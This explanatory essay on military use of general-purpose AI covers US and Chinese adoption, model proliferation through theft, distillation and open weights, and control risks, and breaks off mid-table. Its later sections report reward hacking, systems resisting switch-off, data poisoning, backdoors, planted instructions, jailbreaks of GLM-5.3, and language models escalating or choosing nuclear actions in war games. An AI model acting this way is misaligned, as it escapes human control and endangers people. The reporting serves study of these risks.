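# Should Militaries Build General-Purpose AI? The Case Against It and Earlier Debates About Restraining Weapons Research

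## What general-purpose military AI is and how far armed forces have adopted it

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including ones that nobody specifically built it for. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. Over the past year the US Department of Defense has made models like these available to its three million military and civilian staff, and researchers in China have applied them to military problems. Some researchers think that a military which develops or relies on general-purpose AI will spread it to rivals, lose control of it, or provoke the war that its leaders hoped to deter. Pentagon officials answer that holding back would give the advantage to an adversary. Scientists and governments had similar arguments over the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons, when they also had to decide whether to build something because somebody else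 might.

Military AI is much older than chatbots. In the 1990s the US military used a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to plan the movement of people and supplies. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Harvard study group, cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. The paper's definition of AI covers everything from logistics software to drones, so the estimate doesn't show how much was spent on general-purpose models.

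### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

The software behind a missile-defence radar is narrow AI, if it is AI at all. It uses radar returns to calculate the paths of objects in the air and flags those that look like incoming missiles. It does this faster than any person could, but it does nothing else. An image classifier is also narrow. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled pictures until it can label new pictures from a fixed list. If they want it to recognise a new type of vehicle, they need more pictures and another round of training.

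The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began with a task of this kind in 2017. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Cameron Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon's AI office, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee that Maven's engineers set out to have models scan the video and alert an analyst to anything of interest.

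A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, civilian or military. Mishra and colleagues trace these models to the transformer, a neural network design that Google published in 2017. Engineers choose a classifier's task before they train it, whereas the user of a foundation model chooses the task after training, by describing it in ordinary words, and can then switch to another. The same model can write code, draft a plan for an operation and summarise a file of intelligence reports, though it may be good at one of these and poor at another.

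Gemini, which members of the public use to draft letters, was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose AI. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes staff using the platform for ordinary office work, such as writing memos, making slides and drafting award citations. The platform can reportedly also analyse drone footage, a task for which Maven's engineers had to build a dedicated system, though a chatbot may not do it as well.

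General-purpose models such as Gemini are awkward to regulate because nobody can list everything they do. A government can write down what a radar does, test whether it does it, and limit or ban it by name. Gemini is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and a department that buys it for paperwork also acquires some ability to plan and to analyse intelligence.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and still fall well short of either.

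### Using, adapting and building

"Military AI" can mean buying access to a commercial model, adapting one with military data, or building AGI through a state project. People who object to one of these often end up arguing with people who are defending another.

The Pentagon mostly buys access to models that companies train for the civilian market, paying for versions that run in a secure environment. Stanley told Congress that his office should not try to outspend an industry whose leading AI labs raised over $120 billion in 2025, and whose capital spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion. The models would still exist if the Pentagon stopped buying access, because their main customers are outside the military.

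Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training a finished model further on one's own data. A military that does this gets a model that no civilian customer has. Stanley's office plans regional computing centres for fine-tuning models, for example to recognise the military equipment found in the Indo-Pacific or to follow local dialects in intercepted communications from the Middle East.

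A state project to build AGI would be a far larger undertaking. Some Americans have called for one modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb. Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official interviewed in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), thought this "makes perfect sense" if the only aim is to lead, but that it might spur China to race and make the world less stable. He had similar doubts about a moratorium, which would address the danger of an AI escaping control but might let China or another country get ahead.

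The published US plans contain no order to build AGI, but they include more than buying AI. Stanley described national computing centres of over 100 megawatts in which the government could train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. The Pentagon also intends to draw on the Genesis Mission. Beaumont (2025) reported that, under this mission, President Trump directed the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to turn government data into scientific discoveries. Neither the centres nor the mission has AGI as its stated purpose. Still, a government that trains its own foundation models would be closer to a deliberate attempt at AGI than the US government was in 2025.

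### The United States in late 2026

The governing document is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whose department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In it the Department of War (2026) set itself the goal of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", among them:

- Swarm Forge, to find and test new ways of fighting with AI
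- Agent Network, to develop AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"
- GenAI.mil, to put leading commercial models in the hands of all staff, at every level of classification

The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. New commercial models are to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms followed in February. Hegseth was unusually plain about safety, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does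 what its makers and users intend. Critics of military AI tend to assume that armed forces will trade safety for speed under pressure from a rival, and Hegseth, who heads the largest of those forces, has directed his staff to do so.

In practice, deployment has been slower than the memorandum's 30-day target. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the rollout on 1 September. (Grok is the model of Elon Musk's company xAI.) This may not be a fair test of the target, because bringing in a new supplier probably takes longer than updating a model already in place. Congress has set longer deadlines for assessing models. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) says the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing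 its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones.

Use of GenAI.mil has clearly grown. Stanley estimates that "maybe 80,000" people in the department used AI before the platform opened in December 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports one million unique users after two months. Stanley told Congress in May that the platform had 1.2 million users, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports 1.7 million by early July, along with more than 100,000 custom agents that staff had set up. According to MeriTalk, Stanley said on 23 September that up to two million people were using it each week. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a slightly higher number. The weekly figure is more informative than a count of unique users, which includes everyone who logged in once out of curiosity. Two million users in a week, out of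 three million staff, suggests habitual use.

Early users told reporters that the platform was good for administrative writing, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier", and others worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive material. In combat, Maven has grown from a video tool into a command system with over 50,000 users. Stanley credited it and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. However, Stanley did not separate the work of general-purpose models from that of narrow ones, such as the image classifiers with which Maven began. There is therefore good evidence that the US military routinely uses general-purpose AI for office work, but much less evidence about how far its commanders depend on it to fight.

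Congress has asked the Pentagon to think further ahead. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. According to the text of U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must:

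- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that now exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and how to defend against their use of it
- work out how commanders would keep oversight of such systems, and how humans could override them

The section covers adopting AGI and defending against it, but does not require the Pentagon to build it. It also does not define AGI, so the committee will have some freedom to decide what it is preparing for. The Senate bill from which the section grew, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks", unlike narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

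The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part of its report must be public. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign, as of 30 June 2026, that the Pentagon had set the committee up. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce it, so the committee may already exist. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its members are among the busiest people in the department. Basumallik and colleagues worry that they will delegate the work to subordinates who produce an adequate report but put off resolving the hard disagreements.

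On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Under the order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies that existing law calls artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition, though the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one. In November the Pentagon's AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, but its existing programmes carry on as before, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. Stanley said the office's mission was to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority", which could be mistaken for the announcement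 of a project to build superintelligence. In Pentagon documents from after September 2026, "super intelligence" can refer to any kind of AI, including a program that drafts slides.

### China

China's government set out its ambitions for AI earlier than most. In July 2017, three months after the Pentagon founded Project Maven, it published a national AI plan covering the economy, society and national security. In 2020 "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and related technologies, became an official part of Xi Jinping's programme to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035, alongside the older aims of mechanisation and the digital networking of forces.

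Mishra and colleagues put most weight on "military-civil fusion", the policy of joining the civilian technology sector to the military establishment. Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request, so they have less room to refuse than an American company, which can reject the Pentagon's terms and lose the contract. Mishra and colleagues think the policy could plausibly carry frontier research into military use efficiently. They are right to be cautious, because a legal power to demand cooperation doesn't show how well the cooperation works.

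Mishra and colleagues give one concrete case of a general-purpose model in Chinese military work. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a foundation model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. DeepSeek also offers its models to the public as a chatbot, so the case fits the American pattern, in which a company builds for civilians and military applications follow. But this university research does not establish that Chinese units use such models in the field, and Mishra and colleagues give no count of users to compare with the Pentagon's two million.

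Spending is also hard to compare. Stanley told Congress that, by experts' estimates, the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion over recent decades into the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. Stanley was arguing for more American spending, and the comparison leaves out private investment, which in the United States exceeded that in a single year by Stanley's own figures.

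In 2022, China presented a position paper on military AI at the United Nations that called for safety, human control and putting the shared interests of humanity first. Mishra and colleagues find these commitments more generic than the principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and note that China has not turned them into formal rules for its own forces. The US government has shown little trust in Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on DeepSeek's systems in the Pentagon, with waivers for research and some national security work.

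Congress told the steering committee to look into whether China has a state project to build AGI, treating the question as open. The answer matters because the Pentagon's case against slowing down is based on the assumption that a rival would continue regardless. Stanley summed up that case in September as a refusal of "unilateral disarmament".

### The three positions

Armed forces should neither develop general-purpose AI nor rely on it, because it would spread to rivals, escape its owners' control or cause the war it was meant to prevent.

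Militaries should build general-purpose AI because their rivals will develop it regardless. A country that abstains gives up its security without gaining anything.

One option is to allow the development of general-purpose military AI only if law or agreement keeps it out of particular tasks, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

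## The argument that building it would spread it

Critics who expect general-purpose AI to reach their country's rivals start from the fact that a leading model is very expensive to train but costs little to run. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. To run it, they also need computers and a description of the model's internal structure, which RAND thought a thief might work out from the weights.

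A stolen missile design helps the thief build that missile, whereas a copied general-purpose model may have military uses that its first owner never tried. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that generality makes it easier to convert a civilian technology to military use. A model that assists with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, was mainly worried that states would misread each other's civilian projects. But easier conversion also matters for proliferation, the spread of a weapon, or the means to make it, to more states or groups.

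If both steps are right, whoever pays for the first model with some dangerous ability makes that ability cheaper for everyone else, including states that could not have afforded to develop it first. American officials similarly feared in 1969 that they were pioneering a cheap biological weapon for poorer countries. How much the price falls depends on how the model spreads.

### Theft of weights

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked for good. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security, according to the attackers that a system could probably withstand:

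- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and disloyal employees
- Level 4: most standard operations by the states that are best at hacking
- Level 5: the operations to which those states give top priority

A model that gave one country a military edge would surely be a top priority for its rivals, so level 5 is the relevant one. Planning for it has advanced since 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts a first standard for data centres at that level, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. Actual security is well behind these plans. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that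 OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. If so, they can perhaps keep out criminals but not a determined intelligence service, and OpenAI supplies the Pentagon.

A military might guard a model better than a company can. RAND assumed that a commercial model has to be available online, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. An armed force could keep its model on a classified network. It could also install hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building, so that stealing the weights of a leading model, which fill terabytes, would take a long time. But commanders would also want to use the model in the field, and each ship or headquarters with a copy would give thieves another place to steal it.

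### Staff and ideas

Guarding the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five levels to techniques and know-how, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are small. Participants in the paper's workshop thought that an overheard phone call could have leaked the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's foundation models. Experts consulted for the paper rated leaks through people, such as careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries to exploit. Soviet spies took this kind of knowledge from the Manhattan Project.

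Stolen model weights are immediately useful to anyone who can run them. A stolen training method is useful only to those who already have the compute (processing power), data and engineers to apply it, but it also improves every later model they build. Stealing methods therefore mostly helps large rivals such as China, to whom a method is worth more than weights, and does little for a militia.

Better methods also make models cheaper to train, even if nothing is stolen. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, a model that cost $80 million to train would cost about $10 million two years later. Latecomers therefore spend less than the leader, though still far more than it would cost to copy a model file. The savings are also easy to exaggerate. DeepSeek reported spending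 $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, but that excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires much of the other's ability. A competitor can do this without a break-in, by sending a leading model a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. As the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate, the technique itself is not sinister. Google distils its larger Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions, and academics often distil companies' models for research.

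American officials object to foreign companies doing this in bulk. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop adds that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms.

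*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) treats this as a military problem. The Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on models that the public can also use, so an adversary can acquire much of their underlying technology without accessing a military network. It can also do so with less compute, which weakens American chip export controls. Elbaum cites a public leaderboard on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026.

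He calls distillation a major driver of that change, but the leaderboard can't show how much of it is due to distillation and how much to Chinese researchers' own work. He proposes that the Pentagon place liaisons inside AI companies and negotiate a period of exclusive access before each public release. This could work while the period lasted, because nobody can distil a model whose answers they can't see. For the same reason, a model that only soldiers use would be much harder to distil than ChatGPT.

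### Open release and the size of the lag

The simplest way for a model to spread is for its developer to publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take back the copies.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic,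 a competitor, but US government testers also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI compares their scores on an index of many tests, and its researcher Alexander Barry does the same for cyber tests alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's overall score.

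| Source | Date | Ability | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | Several | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. But in Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026, with longer lags in between. All these figures leave out closed models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer.

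Even so, the lag is short by military standards. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil nearly seven months after the Pentagon announced it would be added. If that pace is typical, by the time Pentagon staff can use a new commercial model, a rival may be able to download one that is equally capable.

### Personal data as targeting material

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that the debate about proliferation is misdirected, because policymakers have focused on the possibility that a model will help somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and have neglected how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Their main examples are Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy, systems with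 which Israel's military has used personal data to select targets in Gaza. An investigation cited in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* put Lavender's error rate near 10 percent. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three systems is a foundation model, but they treat them as a precedent for how personal data can be used in war.

Commercial foundation models come into the argument because of their training data. An AI system's chips and code resemble those of other software systems, and export controls already cover many of them. The system differs in what it has learned, and companies train their models partly on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. The model retains some of this information, so an adversary with access to the model could infer things about the people in the data and use those inferences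 for surveillance or target lists. Khlaaf and colleagues found no reliable way to prevent this. Methods for making a model "unlearn" somebody's data can even help an attacker reconstruct it.

Khlaaf and colleagues then argued that the two limits most often proposed in 2024 did not address the problem. The first was a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that almost no existing model exceeded the threshold, that developers had built equally capable replicas with less compute, and that it exempted the models militaries were using. The second limit was keeping weights private. They thought this was futile because an attacker who can only send a model questions and read its answers can still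 extract training data or train a copy.

Military dependence on these models also gives adversaries new ways to compromise military systems. They can plant false material on websites that a company will later scrape, or corrupt the work of the people who label data and rate answers. Armed forces normally require traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, but commercial developers cannot provide it for their data and labour.

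Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that states may have to keep military systems and personal data apart from commercial foundation models. They want governments to restrict the flow of personal data, extend the restrictions to models trained on it, and assess whether models built only for the military would be more accurate and secure. They are not confident that military-only models would be better, since such a model would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could observe its outputs might still extract what it had learned.

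After two years, the criticism of compute thresholds has largely held up. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models each year. But the remark that almost no model reached the threshold is probably no longer true, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year.

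Khlaaf and colleagues were also too sceptical about what larger models would do. They described the idea that more compute brings unforeseen abilities as an unproven hypothesis, and wrote that neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". In April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Better methods may explain as much of these jumps as extra compute does. But GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from patches that had not yet reached users, so it can hardly have been repeating examples from its training. If these attacks count as within the data distribution because the training data covered writing attacks in general, the claim rules out very little.

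Their discussion of weights included an early description of distillation, an attack that uses one model's outputs to train another. American agencies now treat it as a national security problem. Still, "futile" is too strong, because closed models have stayed months ahead of open ones, and their developers can monitor users, ban them and repair safeguards, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

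The claim about personal data has the least evidence. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a case in which somebody used a face-recognition service to find web pages about strangers and fed these to a foundation model, which inferred their names and jobs. The personal data came from the web pages, so removing it from the model's training data would not have prevented this. Whittaker also told Defense One that Ukraine could not build a system like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. This suggests that data is scarcer than models, which is a good argument for privacy law, which Whittaker favours, but a weaker argument that a commercial model enables its users to target people.

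Keeping military models separate would also conflict with the broader case for not building them. A government that wanted traceable models would have to train its own, and those models would be worth stealing.

### What is harder to copy

People who think the danger is exaggerated reply that a model is only one part of a military capability. Elbaum concedes that access to a leading model gives a military no operational advantage until it has integrated the model, tested it and deployed it across its forces. Hickey likewise says that adapting a model for military use takes work, such as research for particular applications and making the model compatible with existing weapons. A country that stole Gemini would not get American satellites or classified imagery. But if it stole a model that the Pentagon had fine-tuned on such imagery, it would get some of what the model had learned from the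 imagery.

Computing power is even harder to copy. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. A thief with few chips could run a stolen model but could not serve two million users a week. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors could in principle count.

The reply is therefore fairly strong for conventional war, where a model has to work with sensors, weapons and trained staff. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, which require little beyond the model and a computer. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Small states and criminal groups can afford any of these. The chip shortage that limits a large army would not hold back a small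 group of hackers, though real attacks would be harder than AISI's simulations, which had no active defenders.

### Spread without the military

A more damaging reply is that commercial development spreads the technology whether or not militaries take part. Meta and Mistral built the models that leaked, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 itself. The American models that Chinese companies allegedly distilled were on sale to the public. Private investors and civilian customers pay to develop these models, so rivals would still have models to copy if the Pentagon cancelled its subscriptions.

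Military demand could still add slightly to proliferation, because it brings the companies revenue and gives foreign intelligence services another reason to break into them. But the proliferation argument is a weak objection to buying access to commercial models.

The argument has more force against a state project to build AGI. Such a project would be worth its cost only if it produced abilities that companies had not, so the government really would be paying to go first. The harm would depend partly on how soon companies would have got there anyway. If they were three months behind, the project would bring the spread forward by about three months. The harm would also depend on security. A closed project with no public users would be hard to distil, and its owners would have no reason to publish the weights, which leaves spies and disloyal staff as the main risks. Level 5 security is meant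 to stop those attackers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly not got beyond level 3.

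## The argument that armed forces could not control it

Suppose a military builds a general-purpose model and no spy ever copies it. Its commanders would still have to make the model do what they want and nothing else, and some researchers doubt that they could. What these researchers fear most is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop what an AI system does. But much of their argument concerns failures that are less dramatic and more likely. Four are easy to run together:

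- error, when the system, its operators or both make a mistake
- subversion, when an enemy tricks or hacks the system
- accidental escalation, when two sides' systems react to each other and start or widen a fight that neither side's leaders chose
- unintended aims, when the system works well but pursues something its owners did not want

These problems need different remedies. Better operator training, for example, would reduce errors but would do nothing about a model that behaves well only during testing.

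### Eckersley's four dangers

Eckersley's *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018) was an early attempt to make this case to the armed forces. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published it two months after Google announced that it would leave Project Maven.

The first danger Eckersley described was that enemies could easily fool machine-learning systems. Researchers had put markings on a turtle that made image classifiers label it a rifle. Enemies could also "poison" a system by planting misleading examples in its training data, or send it test inputs until they had learned enough about its structure to trick it.

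Second, an enemy could hack the computers on which the AI runs. Eckersley thought attackers had an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity. He added that weapons of the same type share the same code, so someone who takes over one drone may be able to take over every drone of that type.

The third concern was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score. Such systems sometimes find a way to score well without doing what their designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In one boat-racing game, the AI drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Eckersley noted that it was already hard to guarantee that these systems would let their owners switch them off.

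He considered accidental escalation the greatest danger. In 2010 a single trader's actions helped set off a trillion-dollar stock market crash because large numbers of trading algorithms were reacting to the market and to each other. People can usually repair the damage after a failure in finance or on the internet, but they may not be able to if the algorithms control missiles.

Eckersley advised armed forces not to use AI to choose targets, fire weapons or do most command and intelligence work, "in the near future, and perhaps beyond that too". They could meanwhile use it for logistics, maintenance and defending their computer networks. He wanted them to fund research on making AI predictable and to publish the results even though rivals would read them, since a Russian weapon that reacts unpredictably is dangerous for Americans too. He also wanted rival militaries to talk to each other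 about how their systems might interact.

Some of the technical claims are out of date. Eckersley wrote that AI lacked "the most basic sorts of common sense", and that a vision system could recognise only the things it had learned to label. General-purpose models can now describe an object that nobody trained them to label and reason about what it might be. He also judged reinforcement learning unsuited to complex real-world use, but developers now routinely use it to train chatbots. His worry about reward hacking is more relevant now that a method he knew mainly from games shapes models that millions of people use.

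The claims about subversion have held up better. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, warns that enemies could poison a language model's training data, plant backdoors or slip malicious instructions into the material it reads. Unlike a classifier that takes in only images, a general-purpose model may read emails, web pages and captured documents, any of which an enemy could have written. Even without enemy interference, language models make things up and tend to agree with their users, so a model might help an analyst confirm a mistaken theory about the other side.

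The US military has done the opposite of what Eckersley advised on targeting, as Maven's role in the 2026 strikes on Iran shows. He also warned against leaving a human formally in charge of choices that an algorithm has already shaped. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks a commander's options.

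### Why one side's care is not enough

In *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 CNAS report, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig expected the American military to lose control of some of what it builds "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". He included accidents and sabotage as well as machines that nobody can stop. *Technology Roulette* accepts that the United States has strong reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argues that superiority deters attacks but does not prevent accidents. New military technology also spreads quickly, often to countries that spend less on safety, and their accidents can harm everyone.

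Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has a 1 percent chance each year of an AI accident serious enough to harm both itself and a rival, and that the less careful rival has a 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6 percent. Halving the American risk lowers the total only to about 5.5 percent, while helping the rival halve its risk lowers the total to about 3.5 percent. Danzig therefore concluded that America must help its opponents control their own systems, through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties.

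Danzig assumed that rivals would be less careful than the United States. Chinese planners who read Hegseth's January memorandum, in which he favors speed over perfect alignment, could easily conclude that the United States would be less careful than China.

Danzig also thought that keeping a human "in the loop", with the final say over each use of force, brought little benefit and would bring less over time. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he argued that designers cannot rely on the human as much as they would like. Most soldiers see a modern battle through screens, so the software that recommends a decision also supplies the information they would need to check it. In the article's example, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet in 2003 and shot it down, killing both crewmen, because the soldiers on duty did not override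 it in time. The US Army then ordered its batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched the mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

Testing also has limits, because a military cannot rehearse what an enemy will do when the enemy is trying to surprise it, whereas a company can test a self-driving car on real roads. Danzig compared accidental escalation to 1914, when Germany's mobilisation plans were so intricate that the Kaiser's generals told him he could not fight Russia without also fighting France. An AI planner might give a future leader the flexibility the Kaiser lacked, but it might also produce a plan that neither the leader nor the advisers understand.

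None of this shows that a country would be safer if it abstained alone, because its rivals could still have accidents. Danzig's argument does count against being the first to develop the technology, if it then spreads to less careful countries. The head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm had a checklist for new programmes that included a similar question, whether the United States would regret having developed a technology if somebody leaked, stole or copied it.

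### Language models in war games

There is no public record of a crisis in which both sides relied on general-purpose AI, so researchers have studied escalation by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Eight countries, all played by the same model, spent 14 simulated days choosing among 27 actions. The researchers tried five models and three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination. They scored every action by its severity:

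| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Business as usual | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The models escalated at the start, and none of them significantly de-escalated over the fortnight. In the neutral scenario, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02. All the models built up their armed forces, although disarming was an option. Nuclear attacks were rare, and neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude 2 launched any. But GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time.

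Rivera and colleagues called this a proof of concept and warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The difference between GPT-4 and its base version still matters because it suggests that the restraint came from training. Rivera and colleagues cited research in which further fine-tuning removed a model's safety training. The Pentagon plans to fine-tune models for its own purposes and would have to check that they kept any restraint they had.

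CFR's *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls warnings based on such experiments overblown. Its argument is that the researchers tested models as they came, without the adjustments that a responsible user would make. The evidence comes from a counter-study by Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They reran the neutral scenario with a small open-weight model from Mistral, which had an average escalation score of 6.37. They then tried a few changes that need no technical skill, with ten runs of each:

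| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
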